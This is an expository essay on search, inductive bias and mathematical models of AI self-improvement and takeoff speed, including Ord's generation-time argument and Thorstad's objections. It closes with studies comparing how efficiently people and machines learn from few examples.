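Restarts do not always help. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail in a problem about stacking blocks, where random choices and restarts only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that restarts made every method it tested worse on a puzzle called the Market Split Problem. Restarts also do not remove exponential growth. For one class of random satisfiability problems with *N* variables, *Exponentially hard problems are sometimes polynomial* estimates that the time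 needed is about 2<sup>0.035*N*</sup> for a single run and about *N* × 2<sup>0.011*N*</sup> with restarts. At 1,000 variables, restarts would reduce the time by a factor of about 17,000. A machine a million times faster could go from 1,000 variables to about 2,700 in the same time with restarts, and to about 1,570 without them. The gain is much larger with restarts, but still small for a millionfold increase in speed.

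Modern satisfiability solvers also learn from their dead ends. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and record a rule against that combination, which they can keep after a restart. According to *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024), Chaff was the first solver of this type to use restarts.

### Misleading goals and luck

A restart helps a solver that has made an unlucky choice, but it helps much less if the solver's measure of progress sends it the wrong way every time. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated evolution to breed controllers for a robot in a maze. The usual approach rewarded robots that finished close to the exit, but the harder of their two mazes had dead ends right beside the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. To escape a dead end, a robot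 first had to move away from the exit, which the reward discouraged. The dead ends were *local maxima*, positions that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere.

Lehman and Stanley also tried a method they called novelty search, which ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere that earlier robots had not. In the hard maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 attempts, while the usual approach succeeded in three. With a faster computer, the usual approach would mostly have reached the same dead ends sooner.

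In a later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman apply the idea to invention. Early computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer. If someone had judged each early electrical device by how well it computed, the vacuum tube would have scored badly.

Novelty search is also limited because somebody has to decide what counts as new. In the maze, novelty was judged by where the robot finished, which takes only two numbers to describe. If behaviour needed twenty numbers with ten possible values each, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> kinds of behaviour to try, and most would probably be useless. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did poorly when they opened the maze's outer wall, because robots could then keep finding new places outside.

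In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel argues that real novelty depends on luck. He accepts that intelligence has advantages over evolution, such as thinking ahead and copying other people's solutions, but argues that intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" to find what nobody knew to look for. He suggests that the noisiness of the human brain may even help, because distraction leads people off the expected path. On this view, Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had prepared the way.

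Luck alone is a weak argument against fast machines. The solver that succeeds with one line in 1,000 also relies on luck, but it finishes ten times sooner if it tries lines ten times faster. Machines can also add randomness on purpose, as the restarting programs do. Kruel's argument is stronger against the claim that a cleverer machine would choose better what to try, since nobody can aim at something they have no idea of. He compares intelligence to a searchlight and doubts that its reach grows faster than the distance between discoveries. This is a good question, but he measures neither the reach nor the distance, so it remains open.

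### Fast learning and strong assumptions

A learner can choose well only if it has an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions about the problem that lead it to prefer some hypotheses before it sees the data. Hall describes an argument that this bias limits every fast learner. Faster and more effective learning requires a stronger bias, but a strong bias restricts what the learner can learn and makes it more likely to settle on a local maximum. A learner with a weak bias avoids this but takes far too long on any problem of realistic size. If the argument is right, no practical learner can be fully general.

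Hall's reply builds on his point that some scientists escape the assumptions that trap others. He argues that because scientists start from different assumptions, their community can search among biases until one matches some part of the world. His example of a maverick is Alfred Wegener, who argued that the continents move.

Suppose there are 100 possible biases, only one of which suits the problem, and a learner with the right bias needs 1,000 trials. If 100 learners each worked with a different bias at the same time, they would finish as soon as a single learner that had the right bias from the start, but they would use up to 100,000 trials' worth of computation. If every learner had the same wrong bias, adding more would achieve little. This is a problem for Loosemore's plan to copy one expert AI into a community, because exact copies share their assumptions. The copies would have to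 differ in what they assume, not just in what they work on.

The community also needs a way to tell which bias is right. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor provided much better evidence. A hundred fast machines trying different theories might have reached Wegener's within hours, but they would still have had to wait for the surveys.

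Hall also finds encouragement in evolution. Each new structure that evolution builds increases the number of possible next steps, so he would expect the search to have stalled at single cells, much as early discovery programs stalled. Since it did not, he infers that some technique keeps shrinking the search as organisms grow more complex, and that programmers might copy it. But evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success is weak evidence that such a search can be fast.

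### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems express the dependence on bias mathematically. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. The search version applies to a finite set of candidates whose scores the solver learns only by trying them. All search methods that never try the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search on others.

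Suppose, for example, that three closed boxes each hold either a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whether or not the first box holds a coin, four arrangements remain after it is opened, and the second box holds a coin in two of them. Opening one box gives no information about the others, so no order of opening them is better than any other. The same reasoning applies to prediction. Of all possible sequences of light and dark mornings that begin with 10,000 light ones, exactly half continue with a dark one.

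The theorems have limited relevance in practice because they give equal weight to every possible arrangement, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. But in the real world, nearby places have similar weather, and a drug that works in one patient often works in another. A learner that assumes such regularities does better than one that does not, and does worse only in patternless worlds, which it never encounters.

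The theorems rule out a method that would be best for every conceivable problem, whatever its assumptions. They give neither people nor machines an advantage, since human science would also fail in a world without patterns. They concern only the number of candidates tried, not the time taken, so a machine that tries candidates faster still finishes sooner.

### What a concept is worth

How much a correct assumption helps depends on how much data the learner has. Davies and Sankar (2026) model this mathematically in *The value of conceptual knowledge*. Their example is a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilizers work. Without a theory, he has to test each one separately. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can learn about one by testing the other, and he can design a test that measures the effect of nitrogen directly.

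In the general model there are *K* unknown quantities, and the learner chooses which combinations of them to measure. Each measurement includes random error. The learner's concepts are patterns in how the unknowns vary together, and a concept is more powerful when it explains more of that variation. (The concepts are the eigenvectors of the unknowns' covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give their explanatory power.) The learner's success is the reduction in its uncertainty, which is the average variance of the unknowns.

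Suppose the two fertilizers' effects have a correlation of 0.9 and that measurement error is as large as the initial uncertainty about each effect. A farmer without the concept who tests one fertilizer removes 25% of his uncertainty. A farmer with the concept who runs the same test removes 45%, because he can apply the result to both fertilizers. If he tests the best mixture of the two, he removes 62%.

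Davies and Sankar emphasise this ability to ask better questions. In this example, though, the benefit of the better question depends on the model's convention that the squares of the two amounts add up to one, which gives the mixture 41% more fertilizer than the single test. If the total amount were fixed, an equal mixture would remove 46%, hardly more than the 45% from testing one fertilizer. Most of the gain would then come from interpreting the answer better.

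With more tests the advantage disappears. The following figures come from applying their formulas to the same example.

| Tests | Uncertainty removed without the concept | Uncertainty removed with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 90% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.2% |

Two tests with the concept remove 75%, as much as six without it. Once the farmer has run 100 tests, the concept adds almost nothing. Davies and Sankar prove that, in general, the value of conceptual knowledge falls to zero as data become unlimited. This value can rise at first as data increase, because a learner with very poor data gains little from knowing where to look. If the measurement error in the example had ten times the variance, the concept would be most valuable at about nine or ten tests.

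Davies and Sankar also prove that further concepts eventually stop helping. A learner with a limited number of tests studies only the most powerful patterns, so knowing about the weaker ones would not change what it measures. The model also has some empirical support. They report that in a related experiment in Uganda, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received data alone.

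They suggest that this is why people learn faster than machines, since people have concepts while AI looks for patterns in large amounts of data. But the model compares a learner who has the right concepts with one who has none, rather than people with machines, and a machine with the right concepts would gain just as much. The learner also has the correct concepts from the start, so the model leaves out the work of finding them.

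Wrong concepts can do harm. Suppose the farmer believes the correlation between the two fertilizers is 0.9 when it is really −0.9, so that one tends to work where the other fails. If he tests the mixture and trusts his theory, his average squared error will be 17% larger than if he had run no test. This is the danger in Hall's argument about strong bias.

Abundant data can replace concepts only if the learner can measure every combination that matters. A farmer with a million records of one fertilizer and no theory knows nothing about a second one. To learn about it, he has to either test it or have a concept that connects the two.

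## Mathematical models of compounding progress

Learning compounds only when what a learner gains also makes it a better learner. Once Davies and Sankar's farmer knows that fertilizers supply nitrogen, he needs fewer tests for each new fertilizer, but he does not find his next concept any sooner. But if a program discovers a more efficient way to train neural networks and uses it to train its successor, the next discovery may come sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether such a process would speed up or slow down depends on how much each gain helps later work and how much harder the later gains are to find.

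### From steady growth to a finite date

Let *A* stand for the learner's ability on some scale, and suppose that ability grows in proportion to itself:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*.

The left side is the rate at which *A* changes over time, and *k* is a constant. The solution is exponential growth, *A*(*t*) = *A*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*kt*</sup>, where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting ability. Every doubling takes the same time. Raising *A* to a power *r* allows the feedback to be weaker or stronger than this:

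d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>.

When ability doubles, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2<sup>*r*</sup>. With *r* = 0 there is no feedback, and ability rises by the same amount every year. With *r* between 0 and 1, greater ability does speed up progress, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. With *r* = 1 growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The solution is then

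*A*(*t*) = *A*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *t*/*t*\*)<sup>1/(*r* − 1)</sup>,

which goes to infinity at the date *t*\*. This is *singular growth*, and this particular curve is a hyperbola or a close relative of one. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
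|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years | about a million years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

With *r* = 1.2, ability in the model becomes infinite after 7.7 years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), treats the infinite value as a warning that some new factor must take over before that date. The equation can still describe events well until then.

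Human population is the best-known case. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that for most of the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to *r* = 2. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended such a curve in 1960 and got an infinite population in 2026. The curve had fitted a very long stretch of history but failed within about ten years of publication. The growth rate has been falling since the late 1960s, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

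### What sets the strength of the feedback

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that shows where *r* might come from. Its central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>.

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only 41% more progress. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to the growing number of people.

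AI researchers could multiply much faster than people. Suppose that machines do research as well as humans, and let *A* be the efficiency with which they use computing power. A fixed stock of computing *C* then does the work of *L* = *CA* researchers, because doubling the efficiency allows twice as many copies to run. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup> = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1 + *λ* − *β*</sup>.

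When *C* is constant, this is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is singular when *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

If *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.7, then *r* = 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 41%, but harder ideas cut it by 38%, for a net fall of 13%. If *β* is 0.3 instead, *r* is 1.2. Harder ideas then cut the growth rate by only 19%, for a net rise of 15%. In the table above, a million-fold improvement takes a century in the first case and about seven years in the second, so forecasters need good measurements of both exponents. These have to come from research records.

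Ord notes that this model increases the number of workers but not their intelligence. He calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. In search terms, the model includes trying more candidates at once but not choosing better ones. It also assumes that a million AI researchers would duplicate each other's work to the same fixed degree as a million people, though exact copies that share the same assumptions might duplicate much more.

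### Growth in rounds

With a power of *A* on the right-hand side, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of powers. For a general rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time needed to climb from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity,

and growth is singular only if this total is finite (and *f* stays positive all the way). If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the total is infinite. Ability then grows as the exponential of an exponential, which outruns every ordinary exponential but has a finite value on every date. If *f*(*A*) = *A*(log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, the total is finite and growth is singular. Ord thinks the first rule could arise if each of *A* researchers became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size, by learning from the others. But he admits that the range of rules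 between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little duplication or a few harder ideas would push research out of it.

His main argument widens that range a great deal. Differential equations assume that every gain feeds back at once. In practice a laboratory has to design a system, train it and put it to work before that system can help design the next one. Ability therefore rises in steps:

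*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the *generation time*, the time the *n*th round takes. If every round takes at least a month and adds a finite amount, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, so ability is finite on every date, however large the gains are. For example, with *f*(*A*) = *A*<sup>2</sup>, the differential equation gives singular growth, but rounds of fixed length give only double exponential growth.

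Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Suppose the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so growth is not singular even if each round multiplies ability by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, which is only slightly shorter, the total is about 101 units of time, and ability becomes infinite by then even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

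The speed of exponential growth depends heavily on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the start of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. A small share of them arrived late, from the decay of fission products, so the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes. If all the neutrons had arrived without delay, the same multiplication would have doubled their number every tenth of a second.

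Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early example of shrinking rounds. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AI programs then take over. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

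after which speed is infinite. The series depends on every part of the round getting faster. If building a factory, making the chips or testing them takes at least three months, the fourth round reaches this floor and all later ones take three months too.

| Rounds completed | Speed compared with the start | Years elapsed, no floor | Years elapsed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
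| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about a million | two minutes short of 4 | 7.75 |
| 40 | about a trillion | just short of 4 | 12.75 |

From the fourth round on, speed doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. The floor prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but progress is still extremely fast. If each round added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, speed would eventually grow linearly.

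Ord considers such a floor on generation time very likely. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and directs its work, within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model inside stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. He therefore describes a plausible explosion in four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth outpaces any exponential. Then the generation time stops falling, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as ability nears a ceiling.

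A few months of accelerating growth would therefore not be enough to predict what comes next. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and the pattern continued, ability would follow *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup> (with *t* in months), which never becomes infinite. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, because they are a better guide than the growth rate to whether singular growth is possible. He does not find the slower outcomes reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring ten years of progress.

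### Do the returns hold up?

Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could sustain even exponential growth for long enough to carry machines far past people. His first objection is that good ideas become harder to find, as researchers have found with drugs and computer chips. Jones's *β* represents this growing difficulty. Assigning the work to machines would not help, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. Even if *r* is only slightly below 1, the slowdown adds up over many doublings. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes just 15% longer than the one before, but after twenty doublings the next one takes sixteen times as long as the first. In Jones's equation, however, ideas can get harder to find without slowing growth if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate, and AI researchers might multiply very quickly.

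The second objection is that a single slow step limits how fast the whole process can become, as in Amdahl's law. Such a bottleneck sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, which rules out singular growth but still allows growth at a fast, steady rate.

Thorstad's third reason for doubting sustained growth is physical constraints. He notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Researchers may find ways around a particular constraint, but he expects growth to slow while they look for them.

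His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. He draws the same conclusion from transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than any exponential.

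For chess and Go, the straight line depends on the choice of scale. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, which are logarithmic. A player 400 points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning, and one 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1 (counting a draw as half a win). As Ord observes, linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its odds after ten years are 316 to 1. Its expected score has risen from 50% to 99.7% and has almost levelled off.

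Measuring performance by the odds of winning instead of Elo points answers only part of Thorstad's objection. For the odds to rise in proportion to computing power, each doubling of computing power would have to add 120 Elo points. If it adds 60, the odds rise by 41%, and the program needs four times the computing power to double them. Thorstad would still be right that returns are less than proportional. But on the odds scale, exponential growth in computing power does produce exponential growth in performance, which he says no plausible measure has shown. Neither scale measures how much sooner a stronger program would find its next improvement, which is what matters for compounding.

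The value of *r* also depends on the scale, since a process with *r* = 1 on one scale has *r* = 0 on its logarithm. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But some scales have a maximum. A machine's average time between errors can go to infinity while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%. Ord applies the same reasoning to the time horizon, a popular measure based on how long a task an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would handle tasks of that kind with perfect reliability, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having new ideas. He adds that even unlimited computing power might not help much in fields with no clean way to rate the results.

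Yudkowsky argues for strong returns when an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He compares the process to a chain reaction of neutrons in a nuclear reactor. It fizzles out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size. If each leads to more than one, the process keeps going, and it explodes if the rounds are short. He also fairly states the opposing argument that most search spaces are exponentially large, so an effort *w* may bring a gain of only log *w*, and reinvesting such gains soon adds almost nothing.

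His main evidence against this is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not need brains a hundred times larger. People then developed farming, science and computers with brains that stayed much the same. An AI could use its discoveries to build faster hardware and develop better thinking methods, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. Chess programs suggest how much can be gained from better methods. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of the general processing power. That comparison overstates the gain from better methods, because it leaves out the special chess chips that did most of Deep Blue's searching.

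The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky calls his own summary of it greatly oversimplified. The evidence also concerns improvements up to the human level, which evolution made without having to understand brains. An AI that redesigns itself has to find out which changes work, and some tests may take a long time.

He also stresses reinvesting gains quickly. A method that improves a system by 0.1% an hour is far better than one that improves it 100-fold in a year, because the hourly gains compound to about 6,300-fold. This is why he expects a self-improving AI to work on its software and not wait for new chips. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires 8,760 improvements in a row, each of at least 0.1%. Ord doubts that the shortest feedback loops can supply so many. Thorstad makes a similar objection to David Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by arguing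 that a small difference in ability explained why Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one success in the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, is weak evidence about the thousandth round of improvement.

### S-curves

Even if early returns are strong, growth in a finite world has to slow down eventually. The simplest equation for this is the logistic equation,

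d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*),

where *K* is the ceiling. Its solution is

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>),

an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at *t*₀, when *A* is half of *K*. While *A* is small compared with *K*, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as the one for exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value. At 10% it is 90%, and at half the ceiling it is 50%.

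In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis calculates when an observer could tell an exponential from an S-curve. The exponential is 15% higher when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and twice as high when the S-curve is halfway there. He concludes that a process which has just begun to depart from an exponential can grow only about sevenfold more. He is arguing against Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological change to become so rapid around the middle of this century that it will break with all earlier history.

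Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. Computing, for example, moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

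In his mathematical model, knowledge of how to build computers makes computers more powerful, and more powerful computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power. This gives ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which makes the growth double exponential. (His published formula mistakenly gives the exponential of *t*<sup>2</sup>, but the equations do lead to the double exponential he claims.) The extra acceleration comes from rising spending, not from computers that design computers. Spending cannot outgrow the whole economy forever, and if it levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

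Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms part of a larger one, which also levels off. His estimate of how much growth remains is less convincing because it relies on a "knee", the point where an exponential seems to shoot upward. He admits that exponentials have no such point, since its position depends on how one draws the graph. He places the knee where he judges that growth begins to affect society seriously, and assumes that this cannot happen below about 10% of the ceiling. In his three examples (American oil, transistors and world population), the ceiling is 8 to 14 times the level at the knee.

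Two of his three examples are now evidence against his argument. He thought the number of transistors on a chip could increase at most eightfold. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, so his limit was roughly 25 billion, and the best chips passed 100 billion within ten years. Part of that increase came from joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor, the kind of change in method that Kurzweil had in mind. American oil output had been declining for decades when drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed its 1970 peak. His third example, population, does appear to be levelling off.

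In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also compares his own forecasts with an exponential trend like Kurzweil's. He reports that such a trend in the most important events of cosmic and human history would have put new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. This is a real test of a prediction, but the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and a historian who counted deep learning as one would score the test differently.

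### How high the ceiling is

Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit growth, and expects computing to approach those limits within a couple of centuries. Ord and Thorstad also accept a limit, but they disagree about how far above human ability it lies. The logistic equation cannot settle this, because it describes growth equally well whether the limit is ten times the human level or a million times.

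Suppose that ability doubles every year at first and has just reached the human level, defined as 1. If the ceiling is 10, the growth rate is already 10% below its initial value, and ability will reach half the ceiling in about three years. If the ceiling is a million, the growth rate has fallen by only one part in a million, and the halfway point is twenty years away. A researcher who measured growth up to the human level with an error of 10% could not tell which ceiling applied.

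An argument for a low ceiling therefore needs a reason specific to people. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that growth will flatten once machines reach human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, because they learn from what people have written and would then have to wait for experiments, as Kelly also argued. The post also cites the end of Moore's law and limits on better algorithms, though its author calls the point about algorithms the weakest. A reader named Thomas replied that better algorithms must be possible, because people learn from far fewer examples than language models do. He too expected an S-curve, but with a ceiling far above the human level.

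Yudkowsky sees no reason why improving minds should get sharply harder just past the human level, much as Sotala saw no reason why human ability should be close to the limits of prediction. This is a good reason to expect some room above human ability, but it does not show that a thousandfold improvement is possible or that machines could achieve it quickly. Thorstad can accept it and keep his position, since he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence and disputes only the huge and rapid growth afterwards.

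Ord lists several possible ceilings at different heights. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do, and that limit may be far above anything people have built. The best possible neural network on the best possible silicon chip might be well below it. A lack of training data could stop progress earlier still, perhaps in some skills while others continued to improve. The forum post's argument concerns this last kind of ceiling, with an exception for chess, Go and the computer game StarCraft, where a program can produce as many new examples as it needs by playing against itself.

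## Experiments on learning from few trials

A shortage of data slows a learner less if the learner learns more from each example. Researchers measure this by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar task and counting the examples or moves each needs. For years, machines did well in these comparisons mainly when researchers had built in much of the necessary knowledge. In 2026, general-purpose language models overtook people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions.

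### Characters and video games

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, tested how well people and programs learn a written character from a single example. They used 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Korean, Hebrew and Greek, and had 20 people draw each one. In the main task, participants saw one drawing of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all in another person's handwriting. People recruited online chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, the researchers' own program 3.3%, and a standard deep neural network 13.5%.

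The program treats a character as a recipe for drawing it, with a certain number of strokes that have certain shapes and join in certain places. Given an image, it looks for the most probable recipe. By Bayes' rule,

P(recipe | image) ∝ P(image | recipe) × P(recipe).

The first factor on the right is high if the recipe would reproduce the image well, and the second is high if the recipe was plausible to begin with. The program can then work out whether the same recipe, with ordinary variation in handwriting, would also produce a second drawing. It can also use the recipe to draw new examples, which human judges often couldn't tell from drawings by people.

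The program needed only one example of each new character, but it had already learned from 30 other alphabets which recipes were plausible. Lake and colleagues had also built in the fact that characters consist of strokes. The neural network trained on the same 30 alphabets without this built-in knowledge and made four times as many mistakes. This fits Davies and Sankar's result that the right concept helps most when data are scarce.

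*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) compared how much play people and two kinds of program needed to get through the levels of 90 simple video games in the style of early Atari games. The people were recruited online and did not know the rules. One kind of program used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn points. The other was the researchers' own agent, EMPA, which builds theories.

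EMPA starts from the assumption that a game consists of objects, that some of them may pursue goals, and that something may happen when two of them touch. From what it observes, it infers a theory of the game, for example that one kind of object is deadly and another opens a door. If an object's effect is unknown, EMPA touches the object to find out. It uses its theory to simulate possible moves and chooses those that lead towards a win. EMPA learned new games within minutes of play, about as quickly as people, while deep reinforcement learning needed far more play.

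EMPA had a lot of help, though. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It also wrote its theories in much the same language the researchers had used to program the games, so it never had to invent a kind of rule that its language could not express.

### Language from child-sized data

Language is the best-known case where people need fewer examples than machines. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. The challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best model on about as many words as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words.

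The first round attracted more than 30 entries. Many entrants tried training their models on easy sentences before harder ones, but this mostly failed. The winners used an improved network design and outscored models trained on trillions of words. Part of the gap between children and machines therefore came from how engineers had built large models, since they had little reason to limit the number of training words.

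Learning from fewer words can require more computation, however. Hu and colleagues, who reviewed the second round in 2024, found that entries that used more computing power for training tended to score higher. A model can process the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the two standard tracks also concentrate on syntax. A model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without having a child's knowledge of the things those sentences describe.

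Later rounds have added other tracks. In one, a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, which makes the word count hard to interpret if the larger model was trained on far more words than any child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which includes Dutch and Chinese for the first time. This round will help show whether methods that let models learn English from fewer words also work for other languages.

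### Choosing what to try

BabyLM entrants give their models a fixed body of text, but the player of a new game has to decide what to find out next. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and language models make that choice. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some of which imitate processes such as the growth of plants. Participants first explored a world for as long as they liked, with no goal or score. They then took one of three tests: identifying the hidden part of a picture, noticing when a rule had changed, or bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement.

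The researchers tested 517 people and five models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher than every model on all three tests and explored differently. They used about an eighth of their actions to reset a world to its starting state and another eighth to pause and watch it run. These two actions together made up no more than 7% of any model's actions, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time.

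The models were also slow to revise their theories. In the hidden-picture test, they sometimes identified new observations that contradicted the rule they had inferred, then applied the rule anyway. More expensive models did better in 25 of the worlds, but in the other 18, performance did not improve consistently with cost.

The scoring favoured people. Warrier and colleagues had 20 people attempt each problem and used the 80th percentile as the human score, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail problem, people got full marks even if only five of the 20 succeeded. The researchers chose this method because some online participants make little effort. This is a fair reason, but the human score therefore represents a good player rather than a typical one. The researchers also did not test whether resets cause better learning.

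### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a learner

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account the learner's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Under this definition, a more intelligent system reaches the same skill with less prior knowledge and experience. A program's skill at chess is weak evidence of its intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or millions of practice games.

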